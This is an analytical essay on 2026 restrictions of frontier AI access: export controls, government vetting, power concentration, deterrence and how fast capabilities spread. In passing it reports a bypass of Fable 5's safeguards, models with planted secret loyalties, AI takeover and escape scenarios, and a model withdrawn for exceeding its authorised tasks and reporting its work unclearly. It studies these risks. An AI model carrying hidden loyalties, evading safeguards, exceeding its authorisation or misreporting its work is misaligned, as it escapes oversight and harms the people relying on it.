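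The government's main procedure for delaying a release comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. Agencies can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before the public gets them. Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?*, describes this early access as a requirement, but RUSI and the news reports describe it as voluntary. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where a published law sets out the AI Office's power to demand access to models.

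Courts are probably too slow to help against a short ban. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on military use. Anthropic sued, and Fried reports that in March a judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the label, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. The case was still unresolved months after it began.

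### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to partners in a programme to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that a general release would need better safeguards. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software.

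On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. A head start therefore helps defenders only as far as they can repair flaws before it ends.

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. The other, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

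Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was justified. In a letter quoted by RUSI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned emerging technologies essential to national security. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter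 gave no details of the concern, and the government had presented its evidence only verbally. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop almost all new releases in the industry.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in tests, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, Amazon's method gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, is quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) as saying that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of this bypass. The government could still reasonably have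 worried, because someone had got past the safeguards within days of the release and the next bypass might be worse.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5, the safer version, returned to the public on 1 July, after 19 days.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government more access to future models and their safeguards before release. Fried reports that the terms for lifting the controls were stronger safeguards and a framework for early access. The dispute ended in a deal, and no court or agency ruled publicly on whether the ban had been justified.

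### Government vetting of customers

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 partly returned. AsiaOne reports that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use Sol. Sam Altman told his staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The public got access 13 days later, on 9 July.

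OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. It also said GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI gave its own reasons for a gradual release, including uncertainty about what the model could do when combined with other tools, so the government's request was probably not the only reason for caution. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies without any law, process or oversight.

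On 17 July 2026, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of its similar programme, Daybreak. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that both lists now needed government approval.

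A White House official denied that the White House approves AI releases and, according to Constantin, called participation voluntary. The denial doesn't quite contradict the report, because the White House could choose the early customers without formally approving the release. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 Sol also supports the account given by CNBC's sources, at least for June. It is less clear how consistently the White House made these choices later. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access, with strong demand for places and confusion about how it works.

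Outsiders have little information with which to judge the government's decisions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters hope this arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that politics will affect its findings.

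### Restricted releases from September to December

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the cyber risk level it calls Critical. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to some customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for simulated attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI planned to include all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks. It gave them all the older GPT-5.6 Cyber on 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that customers must meet extra identity and security requirements to use the new model, and that OpenAI monitors it more closely. Some security researchers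 complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model did not stay within its authorised tasks as well as the company wanted, or communicate clearly enough about the work it had done. Vetting customers would not have solved the problem, because the concern was what the model might do on its own. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

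Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, found no date for a general release. But on 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free Gemini users still could not use Argon, so price replaced vetting as their barrier. Google also runs the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders a version of Argon with special cyber abilities.

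OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to knowledge as well as models. On 5 December, they announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods, and they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping people develop attacks on cryptography. The companies and the White House agree that the discoveries pose no immediate threat to the public.

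### Which restrictions lasted

| What people could not use | Who could not use it | Who restricted it | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone except Glasswing partners | Anthropic | From 7 April | No general release, but the public got Fable 5 after nine weeks |
| Fable 5 | Everyone, though the order covered only foreign nationals | Commerce Department | 19 days | New safeguards and a deal on early government access |
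| Mythos 5 | Everyone, including approved partners | Commerce Department | 14 days for some US organisations | Government approval, though Anthropic still vetted users |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Everyone except about 20 customers | OpenAI, at the administration's request | 13 days | Public release on 9 July |
| New models before their public release | Companies without White House approval, according to CNBC's sources | White House | From July | No announced end |
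| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities | Everyone except a small group | OpenAI | From September | Still restricted, but some customers got GPT-6 Cyber in November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The public | OpenAI | About seven weeks | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Everyone except testers, trusted partners and government users | Google | 13 days | Release to paying users |
| Details of the cryptographic weaknesses | The public | OpenAI and Anthropic, in consultation with the government | Start not disclosed | Still restricted in early December |

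Most restrictions that kept the public from using a finished model for ordinary work ended within three weeks. The main exceptions were Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not consider good enough. Restrictions on the strongest cyber abilities have lasted much longer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still offers that model only to vetted organisations, so it has kept its best cyber abilities from the general public since April.

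Money probably explains much of this difference. A developer that withholds a whole model loses all sales of it, while one that blocks only its use for cyberattacks can still sell it to programmers, lawyers and scientists. Blocking a few abilities is also easier for customers to accept. But nine cases from one year, nearly all involving three American companies, are too few to establish a rule.

The lasting restrictions have also loosened. Anthropic went from about 50 partners to about 200 in two months. In August it made Mythos 5 available to more defenders through its security product, and in October it opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, whereas Mythos 5.2 starts at $8, so the best cyber abilities became about two-thirds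 cheaper while access remained restricted.

Older models also tend to become available to more people when newer ones arrive, as GPT-5.6 Cyber did. The newest model may therefore always be restricted, while any given level of ability may be restricted for only months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and those companies might release them without safeguards.

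Government involvement has outlasted the formal ban. The export controls were in force for 18 days, but Anthropic's promise to give the government early access remained, and the White House has continued to seek commitments from developers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The published milestones concern how companies monitor and control their models, and none gives customers a way to challenge a denial of access.

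## What changes when only a few hold the best AI

Restricting access to a model reduces the number of people who could misuse it. Suppose one user in ten million would try to cause a catastrophe with it in a given year. With ten million users, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%. With 2,000 users it is 0.02%, even if the developer picked them at random. Restriction also gives defenders time to repair their systems, which was the main reason for restricting access in 2026.

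A small number of developers can also agree on safety standards more easily. Three developers form only three pairs that have to trust each other, while 20 form 190. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay that mostly warns against concentrated power, accepts this as a serious argument for centralisation. Each additional developer also adds another chance of losing control of an AI, although a single developer that nobody monitors might run a much higher risk than any one of several.

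The drawback is that the holders' own behaviour matters far more. If one of ten million users turns a model against everyone else, the others can defend themselves with the same model, but if one of only three holders does so, just two others have anything comparable. Vetting customers doesn't reduce this risk, because the holders do the vetting.

### How a small group could take power

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize control of a country.

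Rulers could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation they need. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse an illegal order or carry it out slowly. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the troops sent to parliament avoided using force, and lawmakers voted the declaration down within hours. AI systems that obeyed only the president would have followed his orders. A head of state could legally replace staff with such systems one department at a time, arguing that this saved money.

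Another route is a secret loyalty. An employee of a developer, or a foreign spy, could train a model to behave normally except when it had a good opportunity to serve one particular person. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the model would behave well in them. If the developer then used the model to build its successor, the loyalty could pass to the new model. If a government bought AI for its army, ministries and courts from one company, all of them might end up using models secretly loyal to the same person.

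Exclusive access is dangerous because the best AI could do work for which a plot would otherwise need skilled, loyal people. The few people in charge of the best models could have a huge number of copies plan a coup, search military software for weaknesses and write propaganda, while their opponents had only weaker AI. The plotters would need few human accomplices, so fewer people would be in a position to report them.

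A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that using AI to stage a coup would make loss of control more likely. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily have people check it as it did so. If the AI had its own goals, it could keep the power for itself.

Most gains in power are much less serious than this. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the word "extreme" for cases with three components:

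- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power.
- They use it to severely disempower a majority of people.
- Their position becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A lead in AI models can build up gradually, open quickly if AI improves itself, or appear at once if someone seizes control of a system. Controlling the hardware can also create a lead. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Those with the lead could then disempower others politically, economically, by force, or by shaping what people know and believe. They could hold on to power by making allies and workers unnecessary, by using their lead to extend it, or by making society dependent on their systems. They could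 also build their values into AI that remains in use after they are gone.

The chip market is highly concentrated, but it doesn't meet this standard because nobody has used it to disempower most people. The US order that shut off Fable 5 in June affected users around the world, but only briefly. Even a successful coup in one country might not count as extreme, because Stead and Hobbs are concerned with the majority of people worldwide. Their definition also covers a developer that could sell its AI to everyone and still capture almost all of the economic benefit, a danger that wider access would not prevent.

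### Safeguards and the resistance of institutions

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and that auditors check the models for secret loyalties. Developers would also share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups and disclose how they use their compute. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup.

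*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests limiting how far one developer can get ahead by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, those models would be about a year behind. If AI sped that growth up to a hundredfold a year, they would be only six months behind, but the gap in effective compute would still be tenfold.

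All of these safeguards need someone strong enough to enforce them. An auditor can find a secret loyalty only if the developer gives the auditor access, and a company that already had overwhelming power could ignore the rule about selling weights.

Existing institutions might stop a coup even without new safeguards. Judges could rule against the plotters, soldiers could refuse orders, rival companies could expose the plot, and engineers could cut the electricity to a data centre. Coups also depend on people believing that the plotters have already won, so one public refusal can be enough to defeat them. These checks are a good reason to think an AI-enabled coup would be very hard today, since armies and ministries still consist of people, but the checks weaken as those institutions hand their work over to AI. Rules for military AI would therefore do the most good if governments adopted them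 while soldiers could still refuse to cooperate.

### What outsiders cannot see

A developer's best internal model is usually newer than its public one and often has fewer restrictions. If the time horizon doubles every four months and a developer keeps each model in-house for eight months, its internal model's time horizon is four times as long as its public model's. If AI sped up research so much that the time horizon doubled every month, the same delay would make it 256 times as long.

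Outsiders who test only the public model could therefore badly underestimate the risks inside the company, such as a model with a secret loyalty or an agent that could escape. They can't correct for this by assuming that the internal model is slightly better, because new abilities can appear suddenly. Until OpenAI and Anthropic announced it in December, the public had no way of knowing that unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography.

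Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that breakthroughs could catch governments unprepared because the leading developers understand the technology better than regulators do. The US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. These figures measure different things, but the gap between them helps explain why officials depend on the companies for information.

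Independent evaluators could narrow the gap, but nobody has settled how much access they need. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it also regulates them. RUSI also expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated. An evaluator who could try an internal model for a day might find an obvious weakness in its safeguards, but would probably need the model's training records and a lot of compute to find a secret loyalty.

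### The countries, firms and researchers left out

In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to frontier AI to depend on a queue. US security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders, mostly American companies, and then other firms that passed strict identity checks. Most start-ups, consumers and foreign governments would get only limited products, such as a chatbot, until the next model entered the queue.

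In a middle power (a country with a substantial economy but no frontier developer of its own), banks and hospitals might face attackers with better AI than they were allowed to use. The country's companies would also have to compete with American firms that had better models. The country would be open to political pressure too. Leicht expects that a US government that controlled access would sooner or later use it as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations. Segal thinks AI companies could do the same and cut off weaker states over taxes or content moderation.

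Smaller firms have a similar complaint. Leicht argues that restrictions hold back innovation, because nobody knows in advance which customer will find the best use for a new model. Researchers who study how models fail need to see the very behaviour that developers block. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't know what kind of access they have. If they miss a flaw, it may remain until an attacker finds it.

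The security case against opening access is still strong. Users with full access could attack others, or sell their access to someone who would. Rivals could use distillation, training a competing model on the original's answers, and leave out the safeguards. Running the model in a poorly protected foreign data centre would make its weights easier to steal. All of this could happen even if the excluded country is not itself hostile.

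But they justify some exclusions much better than others. A ban on every foreigner keeps out a French hospital as well as a criminal gang, whereas identity checks and secure data centres address the actual danger. Security agencies also have mixed motives. Leicht suggests that they might want early access to a model so that they could exploit the software flaws it can find before anyone repaired them. In that case the delay would help spies and harm the defenders it was meant to protect.

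Leicht proposes that allied countries offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If a company broke the agreement, the country could cut off the power, and the company would lose its investment. This could work well for a country with energy to spare. But the contract could not override an order like the one in June, so the country would have to hope that companies with expensive data centres abroad would lobby against such an order. The deal would also do little for independent researchers, because they have no electricity to offer.

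Restricting access can also create the rivals it was meant to prevent. RUSI reports that British companies including BAE Systems plan to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. RUSI doubts that such projects can make countries fully independent. Segal adds that middle powers might never catch up if frontier models kept getting more expensive and AI began to improve itself. Even so, a country that switched to open-weight models would no longer be subject to American safeguards or monitoring.

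### Rivalry between states

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, examines these rivalries through eight scenarios. The scenarios differ in how many actors develop AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and in who gains from it. Pavel, Ke and colleagues revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

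| Who gains power | Several actors develop it | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The US | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The New '90s, AI is better at attack than defence, so the US government takes direct control of it and keeps a lead of more than a year. In Authoritarian Advantage, AI gives dictators the accurate information that their subordinates are afraid to report. China uses it to watch its citizens more closely and to gain influence abroad. In The AGI Coup, a few companies rush AI systems into important jobs, and the systems then take over. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that the American lead will become permanent and takes drastic action, perhaps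 against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when Japan chose war over economic decline.

The right-hand column therefore includes some of the best and worst outcomes for the US. A single leader avoids the chaos of The Wild Frontier, in which states, companies and criminals all have powerful AI, but the outcome then depends much more on who leads, whether they can control their AI, and how their rivals react. The scenarios can't show which outcome is likely, because Pavel and colleagues chose them for their impact and assumed from the start that AI would be transformative.

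*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state has reason to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence whether or not it succeeds. If the rival loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, first by secretly degrading its training runs or attacking its computers, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

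To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, let others see into their data centres, and build them far from cities. They also want rivals to work together to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting model weights and blocking malicious use. States could therefore threaten each other while restricting everyone else's access to AI.

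*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence of this kind works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of detecting a secret project and a 50% chance of stopping one it detects. The project then has a 70% chance of surviving, which the government running it might find acceptable. A state would also have to decide which projects to attack, and AI may improve a little every month in ordinary commercial data centres, without any event as unmistakable as the first use of a nuclear weapon. If the state attacked too early, it could start a war over a harmless model, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

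Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and secret sabotage. Missiles would then be the only threat left. Developers need strong security to keep criminals and spies from stealing their models, but it would also remove the option of milder sabotage, which makes MAIM less likely to lead to war.

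Other RAND papers propose less violent alternatives. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study the race and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI could give rival states a reason to cooperate against the technology's spread. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think the US should put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Unlike sabotage, these preparations would be useful even if the US failed to detect a rival's project.

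### Firms, one government or several

If a few competing firms hold the best AI, they can check one another. A rival has the expertise and the incentive to expose a company's secret loyalty or dangerous model, and customers can go elsewhere if prices rise. A company that wanted to seize a country would also need an army, which a head of state already has. But firms have an incentive to release models before they are safe, and they could grow too powerful for governments to control. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, describe how this might begin. Training costs keep newcomers out, while liability worries and investor pressure end powerful open models. One of their endings, Silicon Blackmail, raises the question of whether even governments could still challenge the remaining firms.

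A government could instead merge the developers into one national project. Forethought expects this to reduce racing between Western companies, although regulation could also reduce it to some extent. But the merger would remove some safety benefits of competition, such as companies scrutinising each other's models.

Combining American AI development into one project could ease or intensify the race with China. If pooling all American compute increased the US lead from six months to twelve, the project could pause for six months longer and still be ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own compute, stealing the model or blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop at the crucial moment. The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them,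 but it would be a more tempting target.

Power would almost certainly become more concentrated. A single project would have no Western competitor to expose it and little commercial reason to share its best models, and it would work closely with a government that already controls the armed forces. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would therefore do more harm than good, but it considers the question very unclear. Its guess also depends on putting the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates. Someone who thought that chance was 50%, and that a single project would halve it, could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship.

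A single project isn't inevitable either. Forethought notes that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also contract with several companies, as they do when they buy weapons.

| Who holds the best AI | Risks that would probably fall | Risks that would probably rise |
|---|---|---|
| A few competing firms | Misuse by the public, domination by one holder | Accidents and loss of control from rushed releases, high prices, corporate power over governments |
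| One government | Misuse, accidents caused by competition between firms | Coups, lasting dictatorship, sabotage or war with rivals |
| Several governments under an agreement | Misuse, racing, domination by one state | Secret cheating, joint domination of the countries left out |

Of these arrangements, a joint international project could reduce the most risks, but it needs the most trust. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one. In RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, the US and China sign a treaty to restrict AI after a serious accident, but inspections are patchy and both secretly keep developing it. A joint project would make this kind of cheating easier to notice because each member's staff could watch the others at work. It would also have to stop members from leaving with what they had learned. A government that could copy the weights and run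 them on its own chips could abandon the agreement at any time. Members would therefore have to divide control of the hardware or the encryption keys so that none could run the model alone.

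## How long restrictions on AI can hold

Whoever holds the best AI keeps that advantage only until others have something comparable. A restriction usually applies to one model, and the same abilities can appear in another model that the restriction doesn't cover.

### How abilities spread

Developers can develop the same abilities independently because they work with similar chips and data, and once one company has shown that an idea works, the others know it is worth trying. OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

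Published research used to make it much easier to copy AI methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when employees change companies, someone leaks them, or several teams have the same idea.

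Distillation and theft both depend on access to the leader's model. A rival developer can distill the model with little more than a customer account, but gets only part of its ability. A thief who copies the weights gets all of it and pays nothing for training. If the leader publishes the weights, anyone can get them immediately.

A company can protect its weights and block suspicious customers, but it can't stop a competitor from developing the same capabilities independently, and doing so gets cheaper every year.

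### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe the effect of cheaper training with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the amount of computation a given sum of money buys, which grows as chips become better value. f_a is the performance a given amount of computation produces, which grows as algorithms improve. Either kind of progress lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Either kind also raises the performance a given budget buys, which they call the performance effect.

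The access effect lets in smaller and smaller developers. Suppose a new ability at first takes a training run costing $1 billion, and the compute it needs then falls at a steady rate. The time until the cost reaches a lower level is

years = log(old cost ÷ new cost) ÷ log(yearly fall)

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the run costs $10 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
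| 3-fold | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Many companies could afford $10 million, and some private individuals could afford $10,000. Cheaper chips would bring these dates forward. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report, the 4.2 years would shrink to 3.2. At the 60-fold rate, cheaper chips would make little difference.

The rates of 3 and 60 are the ends of the range that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives for progress in algorithms, and 6 lies between them. Estimates can differ this much because they measure different things. A low estimate may count only improvements in pretraining, by comparing how much compute different models need to predict text equally well. A high estimate may count everything that helps a later developer match an older model's benchmark scores, including better data, later stages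 of training, and distillation from stronger models. The broader measure is more relevant to how fast a restricted ability will spread, but it exaggerates that speed if the later models do better on benchmarks than in real use.

One pair of models suggests that the compute followers need to match a given capability may be falling at a rate near the top of the range. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An elevenfold reduction would take more than two years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and about seven months if it fell 60-fold a year. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative and a benchmark index may miss some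 of GPT-5's advantages.

The leaders can stay ahead anyway because of the performance effect. By the time $10 million is enough to reproduce the ability in the example, $1 billion buys 100 times as much effective compute as it did at the start. Leading developers have also raised their budgets. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous abilities to appear first at the largest developers and to reach others later.

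The leaders' advantage over everyone else shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and others caught up. But where people compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure a capability lag by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between them. The result depends a lot on which test they use.

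In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed models on average since January, or eight points on its index. The four-month figure may understate the gap in ability. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain of eight points takes about seven months at that pace. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If closed models have just jumped ahead, the lag in months can be short while the gap in ability is large, because the best open model still matches a fairly recent closed one.

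*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber abilities. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks it only matched a model from almost seven months earlier, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it tested few networks. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It does not assume that open models will catch up as quickly with the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

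The US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated a longer lag for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI treats AI models like students sitting an exam:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It based this on the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which it used to estimate both the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's ability scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

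DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on. The lag also varies by ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber tasks.

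The lag is also shorter for someone who can keep trying, because a model that is far behind in reliability can still succeed occasionally. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had taken over AISI's 32-step network in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done it in three of ten. On average, however, Kimi K3 got only to step 17, while the best US models got to step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best models managed it for 20 flaws on average.

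Most later estimates of the lag are longer. In September, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at interpreting photos of half-built furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3. But on 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the lag has grown since the spring, but all of them put it at months rather than years.

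The real wait is longer for some people. The count starts when a closed model comes out, but its developer may have had it for months by then. The best open-weight models also need several expensive chips to run, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Signs that restrictions can slow developers down

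Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so US policy towards China affects how fast AI spreads everywhere. The US has required licences to export advanced chips such as the H100 to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent these chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that data centres outside the US now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some US companies.

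Operators that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence. According to VOA, the department set the deadline at 17 February 2027 in its guidance of 1 December and promised a decision on each case. It is therefore too early to know how strictly the department will apply the rule.

The threshold is low enough to block today's largest training runs. If each chip does 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, 750 chips could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about ten months, but repeating GPT-5's would take more than nine years. This protection weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, by late 2028 the same 750 chips could train a model as good as GPT-5 in about three months. A developer might also try to split a training run across several smaller clusters.

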